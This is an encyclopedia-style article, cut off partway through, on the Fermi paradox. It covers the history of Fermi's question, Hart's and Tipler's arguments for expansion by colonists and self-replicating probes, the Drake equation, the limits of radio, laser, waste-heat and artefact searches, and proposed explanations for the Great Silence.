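# The Fermi paradox: whether advanced civilisations are rare, first, or replaced by machines

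## Fermi's question and the argument from expansion

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that our galaxy holds many technological civilisations and the absence of any confirmed sign of one. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the problem over lunch in 1950.

The size and age of the Milky Way give us reason to expect other civilisations. It has at least 200 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old, more than twice the age of the Earth. Many stars like the Sun formed billions of years before it did. If life on their planets developed as fast as it did here, other civilisations should have arisen long before ours.

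Writers on the subject call the absence of signs of other civilisations the Great Silence, or just the silence. These signs, called technosignatures, include any observable effect of technology, such as a radio signal, waste heat or an artefact.

### What Fermi asked

Fermi published nothing on the question. The best account of his remark is by Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 report from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where the conversation took place. By then the story had become folklore. Heppenheimer (1979), in *Toward Distant Suns*, placed the conversation at a dinner party in 1943. In 1984 Jones wrote to the three surviving men who had been at the table, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, and printed their replies.

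Konopinski and Teller remembered that the group had talked about flying saucers and faster-than-light travel on the walk to lunch. Fermi asked Teller how likely it was that clear evidence of an object moving faster than light would appear within ten years. Teller said one in a million, while Fermi thought one in ten. At the table, Fermi asked his question, which Konopinski recalled as "But where is everybody?", Teller as "Where is everybody?" and York as "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" All of them understood that he meant extraterrestrials. York thought the year was probably 1951, but Konopinski remembered a recent *New Yorker* cartoon of little green men carrying off the city's trash cans. Jones found the cartoon in the issue of 20 May 1950, which suggests that the lunch took place that summer.

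The three disagree about what came next. Teller believed that little did, except perhaps a remark that other living beings might be very far away. York remembered Fermi making a series of calculations on the probability of earthlike planets, of life, and of humans given life, and on how long high technology lasts. Fermi concluded from these, York wrote, that "we ought to have been visited long ago and many times over". York also recalled Fermi suggesting that we had had no visitors because interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or because civilisations might not last long enough. His memory of these suggestions was hazy, and he told Jones to discount them.

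### Hart's argument

The astronomer Michael Hart turned the question into an argument 25 years later in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975). He started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He reasoned that if such beings existed elsewhere in the galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised the galaxy. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

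Hart knew that this was too quick, and he sorted the rival explanations of Fact A into four groups.

According to physical explanations of the paradox, interstellar travel is infeasible. Hart responded by calculating how much fuel a ship would need. A ship of mass M travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen releases about 0.007 Fc². If the engine converts a third of that into kinetic energy, F is 2.14 M, and the ship and fuel together have a mass of 3.14 M. Braking on arrival multiplies the total by 3.14 again, so the ship must set out with about nine times its own mass in fuel. The trip to Sirius would take 88 years, for which Hart suggested hibernation, longer lifespans, or ships on which several generations would live.

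Sociological explanations hold that extraterrestrials chose not to come, or destroyed themselves first. Hart's reply, the most influential part of his paper, is that such an explanation must hold for every civilisation, at every stage of its history after it becomes able to travel in space, since one exception could fill the galaxy. This is the universality requirement. A civilisation given to contemplation in one millennium may take up space travel in the next, and even one that never changes would not explain why its neighbours also stayed at home. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, a recent restatement of the argument, Kipping (2026) notes that other astronomers now call neglecting this requirement the "monocultural fallacy".

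Hart also objected that sociological explanations are untestable. This objection is weaker, because an untestable explanation may still be true.

Temporal explanations say that others are on their way but have not had time to arrive. Hart estimated that they would need less than 2 million years to reach us. The galaxy has existed for about 5,000 times that long, so the first spacefaring species would have had to appear only after some 5,000 such periods, with us following less than one period later. He thought this too great a coincidence. The fourth group of explanations supposes that visitors came and left, which again requires every civilisation that could have settled to have chosen not to.

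Hart concluded that we are the first civilisation in our galaxy. The argument can be put in numbered steps that leave open which premise to give up:

1. Technological civilisations arise often in our galaxy, and have done so for billions of years.
2. Some of them can spread from star to star, and at least one has done so and kept going.
3. Spreading through the whole galaxy takes little time beside the galaxy's age, and the settlers or machines remain in the places they reach.
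4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, settlers or machines from elsewhere are in the Solar System now, and we would have noticed them.
5. We have noticed none.
6. So at least one of premises 1 to 4 is false.

The reasoning is valid, and hardly anyone disputes step 5. Hart rejected premise 1. Premise 2 describes a civilisation that spreads from star to star, either itself or through its machines, and the argument depends heavily on the words "kept going". The physicist Frank Tipler, who took up Hart's argument, later made this assumption explicit in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), where he held that an intelligent species will inevitably expand beyond its home planet and, once it has begun, will never stop.

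### Self-replicating probes

Hart's colonists were mostly living beings, and sceptics could doubt that anyone would board a ship for a voyage of centuries. Tipler avoided this objection by using uncrewed probes in his paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist", which also appeared in Catalan, as Tipler (1980), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*. These self-replicating probes are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. They are also called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine able to build any device, including itself, is possible in theory.

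The probe carries such a machine, a means of braking and a motor for moving around at its destination. On arrival it looks for asteroids, comets and other debris, which Tipler expected to find around almost any star. It uses this material to build copies of itself and its rocket, and launches them towards the nearest stars. It then explores the system it has reached, and each copy repeats the process. The makers pay only for the first few probes, which Tipler estimated would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

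According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the technology, several writers speculated about self-replicating probes before Tipler, in 1978 and 1979, and Robert Freitas carried out the first quantitative engineering study of one in 1979–80. Tipler's contribution was to use such probes to argue against the existence of extraterrestrials.

Sending probes instead of colonists strengthens premise 2 in several ways. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, observed that machines avoid the cost of supporting humanlike colonists and are less fragile. In some simulations, settlers skip the less inviting worlds and leave large regions empty, but Kipping expects this effect to be weaker for machines because a probe needs no habitable planet. Tipler pointed out that the probes, once launched, would continue even if their makers died out. He also thought that if the makers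 wanted colonies of their own kind, a probe could synthesise a fertilised egg from stored genetic information and robots could raise the child.

Tipler's argument assumes that a machine with roughly human-level intelligence can be built, and he relied on experts of the time who expected one within a century. He also considered that a species might refuse to build it for fear of losing control. He suggested that the makers could weave the controlling program so tightly into the rest of the machine's software that a copy without it could not reproduce, or have colonies destroy any machines that escaped. He added that the makers might not mind losing control, and might accept the machines as their heirs. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that such probes would be too dangerous for anyone to build.

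### How long a crossing takes

Premise 3 follows from arithmetic. The galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light-years across, so a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross it in about 10 million years, or about a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

Stops make the crossing longer. Suppose each hop covers 5 light-years, a typical distance between neighbouring stars. A crossing then takes 20,000 hops, and the total time is the travel time plus 20,000 times the length of each stop.

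| Speed (share of light speed) | Stop at each star | Time to cross | Share of galaxy's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 years | 4 million years | 0.04% |
| 1% | none | 10 million years | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 years | 30 million years | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 210 million years | 2.1% |
| 0.03% | 1,000 years | about 350 million years | 3.5% |

The first row is Tipler's estimate for a good nuclear rocket. The last is close to his rounded figure of 300 million years for the chemical rockets of his day, boosted by a swing past Jupiter and the Sun. Hart estimated that ships travelling at 10% of light speed would traverse most of the galaxy in 650,000 years without stops and roughly double that with them.

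Making enough probes is a small part of the problem. If each one builds two successors, 37 generations yield more than 100 billion, about one for every star in Tipler's count. The time needed depends mainly on distance. A real wave of probes would take detours, but a path three times as long would only triple the crossing time. At 1% of light speed, the probes would have to wait about 500,000 years at every star before the crossing took as long as the galaxy has existed. Slowness alone is therefore a weak objection to the argument, and a more serious one is that the expansion might stop altogether or die back.

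### The Drake equation

Premise 1 concerns how often civilisations arise, and the usual tool for that is an equation the astronomer Frank Drake drew up in 1961:

N = R × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out detectable signals at a given time. The factors are:

- R, the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year;
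- f<sub>p</sub>, the fraction of those stars that have planets;
- n<sub>e</sub>, the number of planets suitable for life in each such system;
- f<sub>l</sub>, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears;
- f<sub>i</sub>, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence appears;
- f<sub>c</sub>, the fraction of intelligent species that develop the technology to send detectable signals;
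- L, the number of years for which they go on sending them.

Nobody has measured the last four terms of the Drake equation. The ten people at the 1961 meeting where Drake presented it guessed at anything from 1,000 to 100 million civilisations.

The argument from expansion also depends on how many civilisations have ever arisen, rather than on N. Tipler cites an optimistic estimate by Sagan that a new communicating civilisation appears every ten years. If each lasts a century, N is 10, and we could easily miss all of them. Over five billion years, however, the same rate produces 500 million civilisations. A short L reduces N but not this total, and any one of the 500 million could have launched a probe before it ended.

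Tipler also used the absence of probes to estimate how rare civilisations are. By his count, about 100 billion stars are old enough for a civilisation to have arisen and its probes to have reached us. No probes have come, so the chance that a given star system produces a communicating civilisation is at most about one in 100 billion. With the usual values for planets, f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> is then one in ten billion or less. The limit holds only if communicating civilisations go on to build probes. Tipler conceded that if none lasts more than a century, Sagan's rate still allows ten to exist now.

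### Gray's objection

In *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, Gray (2016, first published in 2015) disputed both parts of the name. He found no use of the phrase in print before 1977, two years after Hart's paper and 27 years after the lunch. In his reading, Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never questioned the existence of extraterrestrials. Gray credited Hart with the argument "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". He thought the name helped opponents of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, by lending them Fermi's authority. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he stopped NASA's SETI programme in 1981.

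Gray is right about the phrase and about Hart's priority, but his reading of Fermi is weaker. It relies on the reasons for the lack of visitors that York told Jones to discount, and one of those, the short life of civilisations, doesn't concern whether travel is feasible. Gray also omits York's preceding sentence, in which Fermi calculates that visitors should have come many times over. If York remembered that correctly, Fermi had seen the conflict himself.

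The second half of the objection is logical. A paradox derives a contradiction from premises that seem secure, and Gray counted at least four premises here that are not secure: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, that the Earth would be among the colonised worlds, and that the colonised state would last for many millions of years. Freitas had already called the inference formally invalid in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985). These criticisms weaken Hart's and Tipler's confidence that the first premise is the false one, but they do not refute the numbered argument, which concludes only that some premise is false.

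Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replied to Gray that a name has no bearing on whether a problem is real, since planetary nebulae have nothing to do with planets. He prefers to state the problem as the Great Silence, which covers every detectable trace and does not depend on interstellar travel. He also cites an estimate that the median age of Earth-like planets in the galaxy is 6.4 billion years, almost 2 billion more than the Earth's, which is enough time to cross the galaxy nearly 200 times at 1% of light speed. However, absence from the whole sky is harder to establish than absence from the Solar System, because we can assert it only as far as anyone has looked. Gray noted that radio searches had covered a small part of the spectrum.

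### Which premise is false

The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Great Filter*, reasons that the accounts which make life, intelligence and expansion all look likely cannot be true together, and that at least one must be wrong. The proposed explanations differ in where they put the error:

- **Premise 1.** Some step between dead matter and technology almost never happens, and the early estimates were overconfident. Or civilisations will be common eventually and we are among the first.
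- **Premise 2.** Interstellar travel is too hard, or nobody wants it. Or civilisations end before they launch anything, or give way to machines that stay at home.
- **Premise 3.** Expansion begins but stalls, dies back or leaves gaps, and the Sun lies in one of them.
- **Premise 4.** Visitors or their probes are here, and they are hiding or we have overlooked them.

Premises 1 and 2 have to be weighed together, because the universality requirement becomes harder to meet as civilisations become more common. If 500 million civilisations had arisen, as Sagan's rate implies, and 99% had failed to expand, 5 million would still have expanded. If only ten had arisen, the same failure rate would leave about a 90% chance that none had expanded.

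## What searches have and have not ruled out

Discussions of the paradox often run together three claims of very different strength:

1. Nobody has confirmed a technosignature.
2. No loud civilisation exists near us. A loud civilisation spreads fast, lasts long and visibly changes the regions it holds, while a quiet one fails at least one of these tests.
3. No other civilisation exists.

The search record establishes claim 1. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, counts more than 200 searches since Frank Drake's first in 1960, most of them for radio signals. Establishing claim 2 requires surveys that would have detected a loud civilisation if one had been there, and the best of these look for heat. No telescope can establish claim 3, which follows only if we assume that any other civilisation would by now have become loud or sent something here. Signs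 of simple life, such as the disputed detections of gases in the atmospheres of distant planets, are a separate matter.

Claim 1 is also compatible with unexplained candidate signals. SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to analyse data from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. In September 2022, its team began re-examining the best candidates with FAST, a 500-metre telescope in China (*SETI@home*, 2025).

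### Radio and laser searches

Radio astronomers look mainly for signals only a few hertz wide, because no known natural source emits signals that narrow. To detect one, a telescope must cover the right frequency, point at the right part of the sky while the signal is arriving, and be sensitive enough. The share of possibilities that a search covers is therefore a product of several small fractions.

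*How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) calculates this product for a "cosmic haystack" of all transmitters within 33,000 light-years that look at least as bright as Arecibo's planetary radar. The radar transmitted about a million watts in a beam so narrow that a transmitter radiating in all directions would need 10<sup>13</sup> watts to match it. The haystack covers frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz and includes signals up to 20 megahertz wide that repeat at least once a year.

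The table applies their formula to one survey of 692 nearby stars by Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search programme.

| Dimension | The survey | The whole haystack | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 10.6 square degrees | 41,253 square degrees | 1 in 3,900 |
| Frequency | 0.8 GHz | 115 GHz | 1 in 140 |
| Time | 5 minutes per star | 1 year | 1 in 105,000 |
| Sensitivity | Arecibo-strength signals out to 140 light-years | out to 33,000 light-years | 1 in 33,000 |
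| Signal width | best below 3 Hz, then gradually worse | up to 20 MHz | 1 in 1,400 |

The product is about 4 × 10<sup>-19</sup>. Wright and colleagues added up the large radio surveys to 2018 and got 6 × 10<sup>-18</sup>, the ratio of a large hot tub (8,000 litres) to the Earth's oceans. Jill Tarter and colleagues had compared the searching done by 2010 to a drinking glass of seawater. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) reports that their estimates ran from 5 × 10<sup>-26</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>-18</sup>, depending on how long transmitters last.

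These fractions depend heavily on the limits chosen for the haystack. Its volume grows with the fifth power of the distance limit, and much of it is empty space between the stars. Two surveys with a wide-field array in Australia account for about five-sixths of the 2018 total after only a few hours of observing, because the array covers so much sky at once. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the calculation gives equal weight to regions where there is little or no chance of a signal. Wright and colleagues point out that coverage is many orders of magnitude better for continuous signals from nearby stars, and that searching the whole haystack is necessary only to prove it empty. If transmitters were plentiful, a search might find one early. The tiny fraction searched means that radio astronomers have not shown the galaxy to be empty, but it is not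 evidence that anyone is transmitting.

Later searches have covered far more stars. Breakthrough Listen has looked at 1,327 nearby targets for narrow signals of about 10<sup>13</sup> watts. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft 2026) searched stars within 326 light-years for signals spread over a broad band, like many of our own modern transmissions. It found 51 radio sources that closely matched the position of a star. Fifty were known natural emitters, and the other turned out not to be at the star's position.

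For a typical star, Croft could rule out only steady sources above 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> watts per hertz. A transmitter that filled his two-gigahertz band at that level would need 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, about 40,000 times humanity's total energy use. The Earth's combined radio leakage is roughly 400 watts per hertz, a million times below his limit, so he would have missed a twin of the Earth at any of these stars. Low-frequency searches have the same weakness. According to *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026), that survey could detect an early-warning radar like ours no farther away than the outer Solar System.

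Brief signals are even harder to rule out. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, note that no radio programme watches the whole sky all the time, so a beam that swept past us would probably be missed. They propose watching the point opposite the Sun, because observers in that direction would see the Earth cross the Sun's face and might choose that moment to signal. They found nothing in three pilot nights.

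A laser beam is so narrow that it must point almost exactly at us for us to detect it. Tellis and Marcy (2017) examined spectra of 5,600 nearby stars from the Keck telescope in Hawaii and found no laser light. The weakest laser they could have detected ranged from 3 kilowatts to 13 megawatts, depending on the star and the colour, assuming the sender aimed it at us with a ten-metre telescope. Their result limits only the number of civilisations aiming lasers at us, and these may be a small share of those that exist.

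### Signals we may have missed

With so little covered, one might hope that signals are reaching us and that we have simply missed them. Grimaldi examined what this would imply. Suppose that n emissions from other civilisations have crossed the Earth since 1960 without anyone noticing. From n he infers how often such emissions begin in the galaxy, and from that rate the chance P that at least one detectable emission is crossing the Earth today. "Detectable" here means that the source lies within a chosen search radius. If emissions last much longer than the 65 years of searching, his formula reduces to

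P = 1 − 1/(1 + q)<sup>n</sup>

where q is the share of the galaxy's emitters that lie within the radius.

If our telescopes reached across the whole galaxy, q would be 1, and five missed signals would make P, the chance of a detectable signal, about 97%. For a search radius of 1,000 light-years, q is only a few parts in 10,000, so a 95% chance requires roughly 10,000 missed signals, or one every two days. For a radius of a few hundred light-years, the required number exceeds the number of habitable planets within it. Astronomers would have to search out to at least 12,000 light-years to bring the required rate below one a year, and the requirement is harder to meet if emissions are short-lived. A 50% chance would still require about a quarter as many missed signals.

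Grimaldi found two ways to avoid such numbers. Almost all emitters could lie within 1,000 light-years of us, or they could have appeared suddenly in about the last thousand years. He considers both possibilities as implausible as the numbers themselves.

The Independent's headline, *Study suggests nearby alien civilisations are highly improbable*, goes further than Grimaldi's paper. His result counts against the argument that we should expect an early detection nearby because we have been missing signals. It does not apply to neighbours who emit nothing. His model also treats emitters as independent, which they would not be if one civilisation had settled a cluster of systems.

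Distant transmitters remain possible too. Grimaldi and Marcy calculated in *Bayesian approach to SETI* (2018) that even if astronomers found no signal within about 1,000 light-years, there would be a more than 10% chance that more than 100 Arecibo-strength signals from farther away were crossing the Earth.

### Waste heat

A civilisation that has stopped transmitting still gives off heat when it uses energy. Nearly all the starlight a collector absorbs ends up as heat, even if it first runs a computer or other machine. The collector must radiate this heat away or grow steadily hotter. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for this heat around other stars. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors that captures much of a star's light.

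Suppose a complete swarm surrounds a star at distance r and radiates outwards at temperature T. The energy leaving it must equal the star's output:

star's output = 4πr<sup>2</sup>σT<sup>4</sup>

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated power. Around the Sun, a swarm at the Earth's distance would settle at about 390 kelvin, and one twice as far out at about 280. Emission at these temperatures peaks at wavelengths of 7 to 10 micrometres, in the infrared. The star would look too faint in visible light and too bright in the infrared. Dust has the same effect, however. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, notes that young stars and red giants wrapped in dust resemble Dyson spheres, and that searches with the infrared satellites IRAS and ISO found no real ones.

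Griffith and colleagues (2015) extended the test to whole galaxies in the G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), using images from WISE, a NASA infrared satellite. Of 100,000 galaxies, none held a civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. About 50 were unusually bright in the infrared, but dust warmed by newborn stars could explain this. Wright and colleagues call the 85% limit weak because it is near the extreme of what technology could do with a galaxy. In a galaxy like ours, a civilisation could use all the light of 20 billion stars and stay well below that limit. Still, finding no cases in 100,000 implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such galaxies hold a civilisation above the limit.

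Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, applied the test to individual stars. Suazo and colleagues (2022) found that at most about 2 in 100,000 stars within 326 light-years could have a sphere at about 300 kelvin that captures 90% of the star's light. In 2024 they searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for spheres at 100 to 700 kelvin that capture as little as 10% of the light. After they removed dusty, young and blurred objects, seven red dwarfs remained.

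Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) then found radio sources close to three of the seven. The most likely cause was a dust-obscured galaxy far behind each star, whose infrared light WISE could not separate from the star's. They argued that such galaxies are common enough to account for all seven candidates. Sharper radio images of one candidate later showed the active core of a background galaxy and no emission from the star. For the candidates without a radio source, the background-galaxy explanation depends on how common these galaxies are.

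Searches for waste heat would also miss some civilisations. A swarm a hundred times as far from the Sun as the Earth would be at about 40 kelvin, and its emission would peak well beyond the longest wavelength WISE observed. A civilisation like ours gives off far too little heat to detect. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, put humanity's energy use at about 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> of the Sun's output.

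### Artefacts in the Solar System

Hart's Fact A and premise 4 of the numbered argument concern our own neighbourhood, where we would supposedly have noticed any visitors. A permanent settlement on Earth would be hard to miss, but Wright and colleagues doubt that visitors would necessarily build one. They point out that people can cross the Earth in days, yet most spots on its surface show no obvious sign of people. Fact A is far from certain if it means that there is no alien machine anywhere in the Solar System.

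The maps are too coarse to settle it. Vidal and colleagues list the finest detail that spacecraft have recorded on each body:

- the Moon: half a metre;
- Mars: 100 metres overall, and 1 metre for about 1% of the surface;
- Ceres, the best case among the large asteroids: about 400 metres;
- Venus: 1 kilometre;
- the moons of Uranus: about 10 kilometres.

A probe the size of a car could go unnoticed on almost any of these except the Moon, and even there nobody has searched the images systematically, though machine-learning programs have picked out the Apollo 15 landing site. On Earth, erosion and plate tectonics would probably have removed any artefact older than about 4 million years, which is less than a thousandth of the planet's history.

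Some researchers have proposed candidates for alien technology. Villarroel and colleagues found nine points of light on a photographic plate from April 1950, before the first satellite, that were missing from a plate taken half an hour earlier. They later reported that such flashes are rarer inside the Earth's shadow, as one would expect of shiny objects in orbit. Other astronomers attribute the points to flaws in the photographic emulsion, and Watters and colleagues (2026) dispute the shadow result. Researchers have also proposed that 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the Solar System, was a spacecraft driven by a light sail, but natural explanations exist and there is too little data to decide. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes a search that found no transmissions from a later interstellar object.

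Ellery proposes searching for traces of self-replicating probes. Such a probe would need raw materials, but he thinks signs of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from natural processes. He considers the Moon a better place to look because it would make an ideal manufacturing base. A probe could build a nuclear reactor there from local material, perhaps like the Magnox reactors once used in Britain. The reactor's waste would leave unusual ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 or barium-137. He also suggests that a probe may have left artefacts in exchange for the material it took, buried on the Moon where only a technologically capable species could find them.

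The isotope proposal is useful because geologists can test it by measuring isotope ratios, and the Moon has little erosion to remove the evidence. But it assumes a specific kind of probe and power source. Normal ratios would count against that design but would not rule out others, including the small, quiet machines that Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects.

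### What the null results exclude

| Behaviour | Where | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consuming a galaxy's starlight | 100,000 other galaxies | Use of more than 85% | Lower use, or very cold waste heat |
| Enclosing stars | Within 326 light-years | Nearly complete spheres at about 300 kelvin around more than 2 in 100,000 stars | Partial or colder swarms |
| Sending a steady narrowband signal | 1,327 nearby targets | About 10<sup>13</sup> watts or more, at the frequencies and times observed | Weaker or occasional signals, or other frequencies |
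| Broadcasting over a wide band | 210,191 stars within 326 light-years | About 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts or more at a typical star | Leakage like the Earth's |
| Settling the Earth | Here, now | Open, permanent settlement | Small machines, or ancient visits |

The evidence for claim 2 is good only for the most detectable behaviour, which is converting most of a star's or a galaxy's light into heat. A civilisation at our level of technology could live around one of the nearest stars and remain undetected unless it aimed a powerful radar or laser at us while we were watching.

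The searches therefore provide little direct evidence against premise 1, that civilisations arise often. The case against it rests on the argument that at least one civilisation should have expanded, together with the absence of open settlement here and of galaxies elsewhere whose starlight is harvested on a large scale. Anyone who doesn't assume that civilisations expand visibly can accept every null result in the table and still believe that the galaxy is inhabited.

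## Explanations on which civilisations exist but are not seen

Anyone who believes the galaxy is inhabited has to explain why no civilisation has filled it. Civilisations may hide, leave us alone, spread only in patches, never develop more than modest technology, or not last. All these explanations keep premise 1, that civilisations arise often, so each must satisfy the universality requirement.

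### How reliable an explanation must be

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations arise and that each has a 99% chance of staying at home, whatever the others do. On average, ten would spread, and the chance that none would is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%. For an even chance that none spreads, each would need a 99.93% chance of staying at home. With the 500 million civilisations that Sagan's rate implies, each could have only about a one in 700 million chance of leaving. For this reason, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) dismisses the idea that self-destruction could resolve the paradox if it removed only 99% of civilisations.

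Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) coined the term "monocultural fallacy" in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. It applies to any explanation that relies on every civilisation sharing one motive, such as a preference for simulated worlds or a plan to lie dormant until the universe cools.

The fallacy can arise even with a single species. A shared culture depends on communication, and colonies light-years apart would wait years for a reply, so they would develop separately. Wright and colleagues compare them to Europe before the 15th century, which as a whole had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, though small groups crossed it anyway. They think only faster-than-light communication could hold a species scattered across the galaxy to one policy.

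However, multiplying the probabilities assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some law of nature makes interstellar travel impossible for everyone, and that otherwise each civilisation has a 99% chance of staying at home, as before. Each civilisation's overall chance of staying at home rises only to 99.1%, but the chance that all 1,000 stay at home is now just over 10%. Multiplying together 1,000 probabilities of 99.1% would give about 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of more than 800.

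An explanation can therefore satisfy the requirement if it names a cause that would affect civilisations that have never had contact with each other. A physical limit could affect such civilisations much more easily than a preference could.

### Hiding or abstaining

According to the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973, advanced civilisations know about us and deliberately leave us alone. This would explain the lack of visitors and messages. But for the hypothesis to be true, every civilisation able to reach the Sun must have kept to the policy, including any that passed by when the Earth had only microbes, and none can have let a stray signal reach us. Civilisations that cannot easily communicate would struggle to maintain such an agreement.

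A single old civilisation could enforce the policy with machines stationed around every star. That would provide a shared cause, but the civilisation would already have filled the galaxy. The hypothesis would then contradict premise 4, because the visitors would be here and hiding. If they also control what our telescopes see, no observation could count against the hypothesis.

A milder version is easier to test. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, suggest that settlers may have avoided the Solar System because it has life, without trying to hide. In that case, if even one wave of settlement began, there should be detectable technology around many other stars. If sensitive searches of many stars found nothing, that would count against this version.

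The dark forest hypothesis, named after a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, proposes that civilisations hide out of fear. None can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak neighbour may become dangerous within a few centuries, so the safest policy is to destroy any civilisation that reveals itself. This explains why every civilisation would be silent better than the zoo hypothesis does, because civilisations don't have to agree to hide if others destroy those that fail to.

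Hiding is difficult, though. The Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen from living things for about two billion years, so a hunter with a good telescope could have found us long before we had radio. Civilisations that use a lot of energy cannot hide their waste heat either. The hunters would also need watchers or weapons within reach of most stars, so they would themselves be an expanding civilisation, perhaps one of hostile probes. Finding an old civilisation that broadcasts openly would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Our own survival is weaker evidence, because our radio signals have reached only the stars within about a hundred light-years.

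### Patchy settlement

Civilisations might instead expand without ever reaching us. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, dropped the assumption that every colony founds more colonies and modelled expansion with percolation theory, the mathematics of how a fluid seeps through a porous material. Each colony has a probability P of becoming a coloniser, which settles all the stars within its range. Other colonies settle none.

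The result depends on whether P is above a critical value, which is about 0.31 on a cubic grid where each star has six neighbours. Landis used P = 1/3, just above it. Below the critical value, colonies that go no further eventually surround the colonisers, and the expansion ends. Above it, the expansion can continue indefinitely, but non-colonising colonies still enclose some regions that nobody visits. The Sun could lie in one of these regions.

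These regions stay empty only if the colonies around them never change. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) describes how they could open up if non-colonising colonies later start to colonise, or die out and leave room for their neighbours to resettle. Landis expected some regions to remain unvisited even in a more elaborate model. Wiley disagreed in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), arguing that reasonable extensions completely change the model's behaviour.

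Hair and Hedman ran a related model over 250,000 years. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), they report that the largest enclosed void was only about 30 light-years across. Our radio signals have travelled farther than that, so settlers around such a void could have noticed us.

Most models of this kind also treat stars as stationary, but real stars move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres a second. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included this motion and assumed that only a fraction f of systems is worth settling. They called this second assumption the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel in which a world that looks habitable proves unfit for settlers.

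If the stars near the Sun stood still, ships with a range of 10 light-years would let settlement spread freely only if more than about 38% of star systems could be settled. Below that share, settlers would run out of worlds within range. But the stars' motion keeps bringing new worlds closer, so the expansion resumes. Even if the ships added almost nothing to the spread, the fastest stars would carry settlements across the galaxy in about 300 million years.

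The expansion therefore doesn't stall, but individual settlements may die. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculated the share of suitable worlds that are occupied once births and deaths balance:

X = 1 − T<sub>l</sub>/T<sub>s</sub>

T<sub>l</sub> is the average wait before a settlement can found another, and T<sub>s</sub> is how long a settlement lasts. If settlements end before they can found others, X falls to zero.

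In one of their cases, 3% of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years. Their formulas give a wait of about 350,000 years, so roughly two-thirds of suitable worlds are occupied at any time, but a suitable world still has about a 10% chance of going a million years without settlers. In another simulation, where a few clusters of neighbouring systems kept resettling one another and the space around them stayed mostly empty, that chance was about 89%.

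The model shows that Fact A does not prove the galaxy is empty, but the odds that Earth has had no visits depend on how far back we could detect one. Artefacts on Earth would probably have disappeared after about four million years. If visits are independent, the 10% chance of no visit in one million years becomes one in 10,000 over four million, and the 89% chance becomes 63%. The Moon could preserve traces for longer, so a thorough search there that found nothing would weaken the explanation further.

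This explanation also relies on uniform behaviour, because the model gives every settlement the same range, speed and average lifespan. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues acknowledge that in reality the most expansive settlements would probably dominate. Self-replicating probes, which need no habitable planet, would also fill many of the gaps.

### Modest technology

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes that other civilisations are neither very rare nor very advanced. He assumes that technology has a limit, somewhat above our level but far below that needed to enclose a star, and that a moderate number of civilisations are near it. For illustration he uses 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between a single civilisation and ten billion.

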